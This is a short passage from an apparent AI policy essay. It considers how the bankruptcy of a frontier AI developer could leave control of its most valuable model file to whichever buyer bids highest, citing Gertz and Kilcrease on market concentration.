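The failure of a large developer would test all these policies. Gertz and Kilcrease warn that a government may lose power over an AI company that becomes too big to fail, which is one reason they want regulators to define how much market concentration is acceptable. But they point out that a market of many small developers makes it harder to control who has access to powerful AI. A bankruptcy could suddenly make that access harder to control. Courts normally try to raise as much as possible for creditors, and a frontier developer's most valuable property might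 be the file containing its best model. Without a rule on who may buy it, the highest bidder could be a company that no safety agency had ever inspected.
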